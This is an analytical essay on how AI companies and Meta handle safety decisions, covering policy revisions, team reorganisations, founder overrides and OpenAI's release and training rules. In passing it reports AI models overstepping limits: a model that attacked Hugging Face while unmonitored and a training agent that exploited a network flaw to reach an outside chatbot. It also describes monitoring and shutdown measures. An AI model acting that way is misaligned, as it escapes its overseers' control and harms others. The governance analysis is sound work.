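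Better monitoring might have revealed the attacks sooner, but it isn't known whether it would have prevented them. Hindsight also plays a part, since warnings that come to nothing rarely reach the press. But these two emails do not seem to have been isolated. Two OpenAI employees told the Times that colleagues had raised concerns for months about the security of model tests, and that the company had either ignored them or acted very slowly.

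OpenAI did act after the attacks. In August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause and new security protocols. A company that wanted to act earlier could require a written answer to each safety warning by a fixed date. The answer would have to describe a change or name someone willing to accept the risk.

### Anthropic rewrites its policy

A company can also make a launch comply by changing the rule. Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), ties the safeguards a model needs to its abilities. Its changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Frequent revision is not suspicious in itself, since Anthropic wrote the first version when language models were mostly chatbots, and they have since learned to use computers and work through long tasks on their own.

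The revision of 14 May 2025 drew attention because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope, roughly meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The version history published by Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

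How much this weakened the standard depends on how many employees count as sophisticated insiders, and the notice didn't include that number. Thieves with privileged access are very hard to stop, so excluding them makes the standard easier to meet, though that difficulty may also be a good reason to exclude them.

In Anthropic's defence, it had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company adopted them early as a precaution, which its policy allowed. Anthropic could perhaps have tested the model further and concluded that the lower standard was enough. It also published the new wording alongside the old, so anyone could see the change.

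The much larger revision came on 24 February 2026. The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organisation GovAI, found that the company had dropped this commitment. Protection against theft by states, which had been a future requirement for Anthropic, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Existing safeguards stayed in place.

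Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept its promises by defining those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

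It also argued that pausing alone could do harm, because less careful developers might take the lead. Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold brings enormous costs, a company has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed one.

The timing of another policy change perhaps deserves more attention than the dropped pause. Anthropic's old policy set a threshold for models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to prepare a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and no longer promised to prepare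 the case.

So Anthropic removed a threshold as its models were reaching it. But it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, and had committed to publishing similar reports for later models that were clearly more capable. The new policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why Anthropic is going ahead with its models, including some that only its own staff can use.

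Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to maintain promises it would break under pressure. They also point out that the old promise was never absolute, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the policy had always been open to revision, though it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast.

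The new reports rely mostly on Anthropic's own judgement, which remains a worry. Williams and Freund note that an admission in a report that the risk is too high would attract less attention than a pause.

### When is it legitimate to change the rule?

A revision to a safety rule is legitimate, roughly, if the company would have made it with no model waiting for release. Outsiders can't observe that, and executives may not be sure of it themselves. But outsiders can check whether the new rule applied to a model already in testing, whether the company gave reasons that would hold for any model, and whether it said plainly where the new rule was weaker.

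Anthropic did well on openness in February 2026. It called the new version a comprehensive rewrite, explained what had not worked, and separated its own commitments from what it wanted the industry to do. The May 2025 change was also public, but its timing was less reassuring. Anthropic made it just before a launch and called it minor, which is a poor combination even if that description was fair.

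An earlier revision shows how ordinary the temptation is. In October 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than its policy required. Its argument that the old deadline encouraged rushed and worse testing is plausible. Still, it responded to the missed deadline by adopting a new policy that extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

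Companies could address much of this by completing each review under the rule in force when it began. A launch that could not meet that rule would then need an exception, which has an advantage over a revision because it covers only one model and can expire. Claude Opus 4 might still have come out on the same day, but Anthropic would have had to meet the earlier wording on insiders, record an exception, or conclude that the model did not need the ASL-3 standard.

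### Moving the reviewers

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself.

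OpenAI rejects the word "disbanded". After TNW published its article, a spokesperson said that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added this to the article and admitted that it should have asked the company first. In both accounts, separate people handle separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

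CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman defending the new structure as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". There is a good argument for this. A central safety team's warnings can end up filed and ignored, and its members may know less about a model than the people building it. A biologist who works beside the engineers every day may notice a problem months before a formal review, when it is still easy to fix. TNW makes much the same argument and points out that many security organisations have spread their staff this way.

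The drawback is that fewer people look at the whole model. A model could fall just short of the danger thresholds in both biology and cybersecurity, for example, and each specialist might correctly clear it. Somebody still has to assess what a person could do with both abilities together. At OpenAI that would presumably be Jain, whose job then becomes more important and harder to do well.

Safety specialists' independence may matter more than which team they work in. They have more reason to keep quiet if their pay and promotion depend on the manager of a launch than if they report to a head of safety. TNW's original article raised the concern that judgements about critical risks would now be made within the teams shipping the product. OpenAI's statement about Jain partly answers this concern, if she has real authority over those specialists.

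OpenAI was also losing people who knew how the old arrangements worked. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. One source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

None of this shows that the reorganisation weakened a particular review. OpenAI slowed work on a model in early August because of its cyber abilities, and in September Jain herself explained the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. A reorganisation would be more suspicious if it came while the reviewers were objecting to a launch, or if it left one of their duties unassigned. The second would be easy to check if OpenAI published a list of the old team's duties and who now has each one.

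### What an exception log would have caught

An exception log records each departure from a control, including who allowed it, why and for how long. It can work only if a control exists and someone realises they are departing from it. On the public evidence, probably none of the six cases met both conditions under the rules that applied at the time.

| Case | Would it have been in the log? | What would have left a trace |
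|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Probably not, once the recommendation to block was gone | The reviewers' original, kept with the file |
| GPT-4o tests, 2024 | Only if the rules set a minimum testing time, and none is known | A minimum testing time |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No, because the testers could not block a launch | OpenAI's later commitment to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block |
| Emails about monitoring, 2026 | No, because nobody formally waived anything | A deadline for answering warnings in writing |
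| Anthropic's policy, 2025 and 2026 | No, because later launches fell under the new wording | The public version history, which exists |
| Preparedness team, 2026 | No, because moving staff waives no control | A list of duties and their new owners |

Whether a log of overrides could have recorded the Bard launch depends on whose account is right. If Gennai passed the reviewers' objection to the senior leaders in some form, they overrode it when they decided to launch. If she removed it, they had nothing to override, and even a completely honest log would have had no entry for the launch.

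Anthropic's revisions would not have appeared in a log either, but they are among the best documented of these decisions because the company publishes each version of its policy with a date. Anyone can compare those dates with its launch dates. A log could refer to this history whenever a model comes out under a rule that changed during its testing.

Two of the gaps would be fairly easy to close. If a company sets a minimum testing time, somebody must sign an exception to shorten a test. The same applies to launching against expert testers' advice, if those testers have the power to block a launch. The emails about monitoring are harder to deal with, because an executive would first have to recognise a colleague's worried message as a request for a decision.

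## What happens when the person overruling safety staff also controls the company?

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 because he did not control the votes that appointed them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, controls the votes that elect its directors, and Elon Musk has similar power over xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. When either man overrules his safety staff, the staff have nobody above him in the company to appeal to.

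Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. A founder with most of the votes can therefore replace any director who tries to dismiss him. He can have most of the votes while owning a minority of the shares, because many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes. If a company has 1,000 shares and the founder's 100 carry ten votes each, he casts 1,000 votes and the other shareholders cast 900. At ten votes a share, he keeps his majority as long as he owns more than one-eleventh of the shares. Mark Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta also carry ten votes each and give him roughly 60% of the votes. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors.

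Founder control can help safety. In the hypothetical $20 million delay, launching on time was better for the company and worse for everyone else. A hired chief executive might lose his job for choosing the delay, but a controlling founder would not. However, the founder is equally free to launch on time, and staff who object can only try to persuade him.

When a founder controls the company, it is very hard for his override to count as formal. He may have the authority, record his decision and give the directors his reasons, but they can only argue or resign, because he could replace them if they reversed him. The people who can do more are outside the company, and they may not see the record for years.

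Some Meta executives have described their company this way. In internal messages from 2016, Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, and a colleague complained that Zuckerberg was "the only non-middle-manager" there. A third executive called the company "an absolute dictatorship". The messages appear in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint*, part of a 2023 lawsuit over Instagram's effects on young people. People exaggerate when they grumble in private, but the same filing describes a decision consistent with these remarks.

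### The cosmetic-surgery filters

Instagram's filters alter a person's face in a photo or video. They are much simpler than a chatbot, but the dispute over them is an unusually well-documented case of a founder overruling his staff.

Meta had a commercial reason to want beauty filters, since its research suggested they kept popular creators on Snapchat, a rival app. In October 2018, Meta commissioned a literature review from a psychologist at Duke University, who concluded that the risks of editing selfies "far outweigh the benefits". Meta introduced the filters anyway. A year later, journalists and mental health experts criticised filters that imitated plastic surgery, and Meta temporarily banned them.

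In November 2019 staff proposed a permanent ban on effects that reshaped a face in ways only surgery could achieve. It would still have allowed effects that added make-up or turned users into animals. Andrew Bosworth, then head of augmented and virtual reality, objected that people would move to apps that were likely to be less restrained. Instagram's head of public policy answered that Meta had consulted nearly 20 outside experts, who were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, also wanted to keep the ban.

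Zuckerberg cancelled an April 2020 meeting to discuss the proposal, according to the Washington State Attorney General's summary of the states' joint lawsuit. The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms*, which covers a similar lawsuit by Massachusetts, reports that he cancelled it one day before it was due to take place. He allegedly vetoed the ban by email that same day because it "felt paternalistic". Later that week, the vice president of product design told him that she would support his decision but wanted to "just say for the record" that she thought it was wrong.

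It is less clear how much of the experts' advice Zuckerberg had read. In Washington's summary, the head of public policy wrote to him that the experts were nearly unanimous, but Tennessee presents the same remark as part of her reply to Bosworth. The cancelled meeting would have been an obvious chance for him to hear the advice.

There is a reasonable case for his decision. The ban also applied to adults, who can legally have cosmetic surgery, and Bosworth could have been right that they would go elsewhere. These arguments are weaker for 13-year-olds. Nearly a year later, an employee suggested blocking the filters only for under-18s, which would have dealt with much of the danger without restricting adults. Tennessee alleged in 2023 that Meta had never done this. A Meta spokesperson told The Hill that the company banned filters that directly promoted cosmetic surgery. In 2026, Meta said it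 already had a policy of blocking teenagers from cosmetic-surgery filters, but did not say when the policy began.

Zuckerberg had the authority to lift the ban, and he gave a written reason, though a thin one. The vice president's objection was also in writing, but it had already reached the most powerful person at Meta. It stayed in the company's files until state investigators obtained it.

A controlling founder can also stop a proposal by not answering it. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, emailed Zuckerberg to recommend more investment in users' well-being. He had received no reply by November, when he wrote again. The OpenAI employees who got an unhelpful answer about monitoring could have appealed to someone above the executive, but Clegg was already writing to the person who controlled the company.

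### AI companions for teenagers

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, later obtained staff messages about them for a child-safety lawsuit. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the messages that became public in January 2026.

Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with his safety staff on some points. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, had argued against letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global safety head, supported him. In February 2024 an employee reported that Zuckerberg also opposed this and wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers. But according to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted the overall approach to be "less restrictive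 than proposed", with an emphasis on choice and "non-censorship".

He reportedly overruled the staff on parental controls. In March 2024 an employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentioned work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Clegg, too, thought the company's approach to sexualised companions was unwise.

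Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents". He said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit companions not be available to younger users. His reading of the February message is fair, but it does not address the claim about parental controls.

The evidence for that claim is indirect. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages that the state cited, so the public has only one employee's account of what managers said he had decided. He may have said something narrower. When Altman told Murati that the lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, she could ask the lawyer. A Meta employee who doubted that something was a "Mark decision" would have had to ask Zuckerberg, and few people would do that to check their manager's word. Requiring the founder to put his overrides in writing himself would protect him as well as the staff.

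In August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the passage an error and said it was changing its policies. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico documents became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to companions until it could produce a new version.

### The cases against Meta

A Santa Fe jury decided the first part of New Mexico's case against Meta in March 2026. It found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to restrict its chatbots' interactions with minors, among other changes. His order applies only to children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, according to *A New Mexico judge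 ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The states' joint case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Mosseri had started testifying, and the court expected to hear from Zuckerberg, when the parties announced a settlement on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, but roughly 30% of that depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching terms, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation. The court has entered the consent judgment that puts the settlement into effect, PPC Land reported.

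Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Jackson (2026) noted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that Zuckerberg would not face cross-examination. The Oakland jury therefore never ruled on the states' account of how he lifted the filter ban.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists among the settlement's terms a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for under-18s, similar to what the employee had suggested about five years earlier. Meta must also bring in an independent auditor with broad access to information and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. But Torrez complained that the settlement lacked the direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors that his state had won in court.

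Meta can afford these sums. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta's shares fell by about half a percent after Biedscheid's ruling and soon regained most of the loss, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

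In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The state's lawyers had argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that the shares were up 2% after the announcement. Investors may have been expecting a successful appeal or good quarterly results, which were due that afternoon. If the shares did fall steeply, shareholders could sell but, unlike those at most companies, could not replace the chief executive. The pressure on Zuckerberg would therefore come mainly from the loss to his own fortune.

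### Grok's instructions

It is harder to find out who made the decisions at xAI. Grok answers questions on Musk's social network, X, and follows a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed that prompt. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said its code review had been "circumvented".

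The company did not identify the person responsible, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that it also did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, which encouraged speculation about his role, but there is no public evidence that he or any other executive ordered the change. An employee could have made it to please or embarrass him.

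If xAI's account is right, someone without authority bypassed a review that should have stopped them. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). This time, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In one of the first published prompts, xAI told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", Newsday reported. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI went further in July, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, which led users to complain of a shift to the right. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The Decoder reported that xAI reversed changes to the prompt after the chatbot's racist responses.

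The measures from May did not prevent this, and the extra review may never have had a chance to. A second reviewer can catch an employee who acts without permission but is much less likely to block a change the company's leaders want. xAI made the July change openly, but who ordered it is not public either. Publishing the prompts did let outsiders read the new instruction and compare it with Grok's answers.

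### The image scandal of January 2026

Published prompts were little help with Grok's image generator. xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025, and in December it made other people's pictures on X easy to edit. Over the next few weeks, users used Grok to undress women in ordinary photographs. Some of the sexualised images showed children.

CNN reported in January that Musk had resisted safeguards for Grok. He had reportedly been unhappy about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting some weeks earlier. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of xAI, without emails or meeting notes like those New Mexico obtained from Meta. Even if the report is accurate, complaining about a restriction is different from ordering staff to remove it, though employees may feel little difference when the complaint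 comes from the owner.

xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users. In mid-January it said that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation into X, and three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores.

### What restrained the two companies

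| Decision or change | Outside pressure | Time until the company changed course |
|---|---|---|
| Meta lifts the filter ban, April 2020 | State lawsuits | Up to six years, depending on when Meta began blocking teenagers |
| Meta releases AI companions, early 2024 | Press reports and New Mexico's lawsuit | About two years for teenagers' access |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Complaints on X and press reports | About a day |
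| Grok's prompt, July 2025 | Complaints on X and press reports | Days |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | National bans and investigations | About three weeks |

The difference in speed probably has more to do with how visible the harm was than with the two founders. Anyone on X could see Grok's answers and post a screenshot. A teenager who feels worse about her face after months of using a filter leaves much less evidence for a journalist to find, and a conversation with an AI companion is private.

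Publicity could also make Meta act quickly. Its own literature review did not keep the surgery filters off Instagram in 2018, but bad press led to a temporary ban a year later. Lawsuits took longer and achieved more lasting changes. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that James Steyer, head of the campaign group Common Sense Media, thought Zuckerberg settled because of damaging evidence at the trial and pending legislation in California. Steyer was guessing at Zuckerberg's motives, but the timing is consistent with his explanation.

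Little evidence suggests that advertisers influenced any of these decisions. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, and its revenue still grew that year. Staff had limited influence as well. OpenAI's employees got Altman back by threatening to leave together, but the Meta vice president who objected to the filters promised to support the decision. CNN reported that three people who worked on safety had left xAI shortly before the image scandal, but their departures did not prevent it.

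Courts and journalists relied heavily on what Meta's employees had written down. Meta began restricting access to sensitive findings in August 2021, when it learned that the Wall Street Journal was about to report on its research. One employee wrote that the results of a survey of bad experiences on Instagram went to a "66-person secret group" to avoid leaks. The restrictions also left fewer people inside the company who knew enough to object.

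New Mexico asked for a court-appointed monitor who could investigate Meta's systems and take confidential reports from its employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Meta called the state's focus on a single platform misguided and said the state's proposals would infringe parents' rights and free expression. The auditor in the multistate settlement has a narrower job, checking for five years whether Meta keeps to the agreed terms. Those terms might not cover a new romantic chatbot for teenagers, even if an employee objected to it.

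## Who may overrule a safety finding under AI companies' current rules?

Mark Zuckerberg could lift the filter ban because he controlled Meta. At OpenAI, a published document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), gives the chief executive the power to overrule safety staff. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes every final decision about releasing a model, including whether to accept the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, only makes recommendations.

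Publishing such a rule at least settles who is entitled to overrule the reviewers. With the Deployment Safety Board, outsiders had to guess.

### How a model reaches the chief executive

The framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each danger has two thresholds. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

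Staff test the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. The group either judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. It must "strive" to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

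The group's finding on whether to release a model is advice, but the group does decide a few other matters. It approves the descriptions of how each catastrophe might happen and rules on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's latest account of its safeguards, the group also decides whether to publish a safety incident when staff disagree.

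The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions for the group when needed. OpenAI says the short terms are meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. But a member who keeps objecting to launches depends for reappointment on the person who wants to launch.

### Deciding without the reviewers

OpenAI added a clause "for the avoidance of doubt" saying that its leadership can make decisions without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster". This sensibly prevents members from blocking a release indefinitely by never finishing their review, without having to defend a refusal. But the clause isn't limited to cases of delay. It doesn't require an emergency or set a minimum time that the chief executive must wait.

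By Mira Murati's account, Sam Altman attributed GPT-4 Turbo's exemption to the lawyers, which gave her a claim she could check. Today, OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive go ahead without the Safety Advisory Group, so he would not need to cite the lawyers. He would have one less reason to mislead anyone, but his colleagues would have no such claim to check.

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a release even if the group finds that the model's safeguards are too weak. OpenAI must document the group's decision and reasoning, and for a major release it promises to publish its own reasoning for going ahead, though it may shorten or redact this. The framework does not specifically require the chief executive to write down why he rejected the group's advice, or to tell the board's Safety and Security Committee that he did. The committee can ask for reports and review the decision, and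 the board can reverse it, but they would first have to learn that he had overruled the group.

The rules permit a formal override but don't ensure that every override is formal. The chief executive's decision passes all four tests if he sends the committee a memo, but he may still have followed the framework if he approves the release with a single word and the committee asks no questions.

OpenAI's employees might notice the disagreement before the directors do. They are allowed to request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Anyone who compared Monday's recommendation with Tuesday's launch would see the conflict. They could report a concern, but it would be hard to call the launch a violation because the framework lets the chief executive reject the recommendation.

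An override can also be hard to recognise from the outside. OpenAI promises not to release a model above the High threshold until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group assesses whether they do, and the chief executive makes the final decision. He never has to waive the rule, because he can read the same Safeguards Report as the group and conclude that the safeguards are sufficient. The published record would then show that the model met the company's standard. Outsiders would know that the reviewers had disagreed only if OpenAI chose to include their view.

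### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The framework also allows OpenAI to lower the standard itself. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
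- It publicly acknowledges the reduction.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this clause is that safeguards on one model do little good when criminals can use another. Suppose a rival's model creates a 4% chance of a catastrophic attack this year, and OpenAI's model would raise this to 4.1% with full safeguards or 4.3% with lighter ones. The lighter safeguards would give users a more helpful product, and most of the danger would exist either way.

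These figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the word "meaningfully", which the framework doesn't quantify. Even a difference of 0.2 percentage points has an expected cost of $400 million if the attack would cause $200 billion of damage. The chief executive has the final say on whether that difference is meaningful, and he also knows how much the company would earn by using the lighter safeguards.

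OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom. It prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's but allows it to come close. If safeguards were scored out of ten, and a careless rival scored three, OpenAI could drop from eight to four and still satisfy that condition. Other companies with the same clause could do the same. The main remaining limit would then be the first condition, which depends on OpenAI's own estimate of the risk.

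The second condition requires OpenAI to tell the public when it lowers its standard because of a competitor. This is better than anything the framework requires for an ordinary override, where OpenAI does not have to announce that the chief executive rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice under the usual standard.

### What changed in 2026

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. It did not change decision rights. OpenAI refers readers who want details of who decides on a release to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework that contains the filibuster clause. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

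The new document does improve the record, because it requires a written justification for accepting residual risk, where the chief executive can state his reasons even if he disagrees with his reviewers. Advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts informs this justification "as available and appropriate", so the document seems to allow a justification written without advice from either.

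It is also harder to change quietly. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the company must publish them with its justification within 30 days. Under the Preparedness Framework's weaker procedure, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The chief executive can therefore rewrite the framework meant to guide their own decisions, though the board can reverse the change.

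OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

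The old text gave little detail on this point. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for such a model. OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, which is some evidence that the rule had an effect. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, so the company was still applying the framework while rewriting it.

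One new rule, which took effect immediately, requires monitoring whenever OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model that attacked Hugging Face had been running without monitoring because, as Constantin relates, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed, so people will probably ask for exceptions, and somebody will need the authority to refuse them.

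### A veto over training runs

OpenAI's training guidelines, published on 28 September 2026, assign decision rights very differently. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process. Before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, the training team prepares a safety case. Another staff member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The safety case then goes to several senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run.

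*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) lists the reviewers as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and says each of them "should" have a veto. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Both Chinese reports add that the company had begun implementing the recommendations. In late September, the veto was therefore more than a proposal but not yet an established rule.

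| Question | Releasing a model (framework of April 2025) | Training a model (guidelines of September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Training team, with a dissent from another member of staff |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| Who chooses the reviewers? | Chief executive or a delegate | They review because of the posts they hold |
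| Can the company go ahead without their agreement? | Yes | No, if the veto works as described |
| What goes on record? | The group's decision and reasons, and public reasons for major releases | Safety case, dissent report and the team's response |
| Who can see it? | Board committee on request, and employees in summary | Board committee and auditors |
| Status | Applied to Astra in September 2026, with a rewrite under way | Partly in use, with a formal framework still to come |

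One person can approve a release over the reviewers' objections, whereas any one reviewer can block a training run. The rule for training runs is much more protective, but it will also stop more harmless work. If three reviewers each wrongly object to one sound run in ten, independently of one another, they will stop 27% of sound runs.

The two rules could also conflict. The Preparedness Framework gives the chief executive "all final decisions", and a safety case for training would presumably include judgements about residual risk. If the head of safety vetoes a run and the chief executive wants it to continue, each could cite one of the rules in support. OpenAI could settle this with one sentence in the rewritten framework on whose decision prevails.

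The dissent report might be useful even without the veto. At Google, the objection to Bard may have disappeared when Jen Gennai edited her reviewers' evaluation. OpenAI's guidelines put the objection in a separate document, which the people it criticises have to answer. The report's usefulness depends heavily on who writes it, since a colleague who shares a manager and a deadline with the training team has reasons to soften the criticism. OpenAI would also hold the senior leaders in charge of training responsible for the safety case in their performance reviews, which should give them a reason to want the case to be good.

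People must also feel safe enough to dissent. In October 2026, three former employees wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and two other oversight bodies after OpenAI had fired them. One, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the working norms of the time, that they did not leak to the press, and that their dismissal left colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have had good reasons for firing them. But if colleagues did become afraid to speak, the company may find it harder to get a frank dissent report.

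### Automatic pauses

Under the September guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. An executive could still order a restart, but that would require a deliberate step, whereas the emails about monitoring earlier in 2026 allowed executives to keep a test going by changing nothing. OpenAI also wants to keep records that nobody can alter of what its AI agents do during training, testing and internal use.

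An incident on 20 September shows why this might help. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the job. By November, OpenAI said its systems would automatically stop a job if they detected such a connection, and that a central system could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

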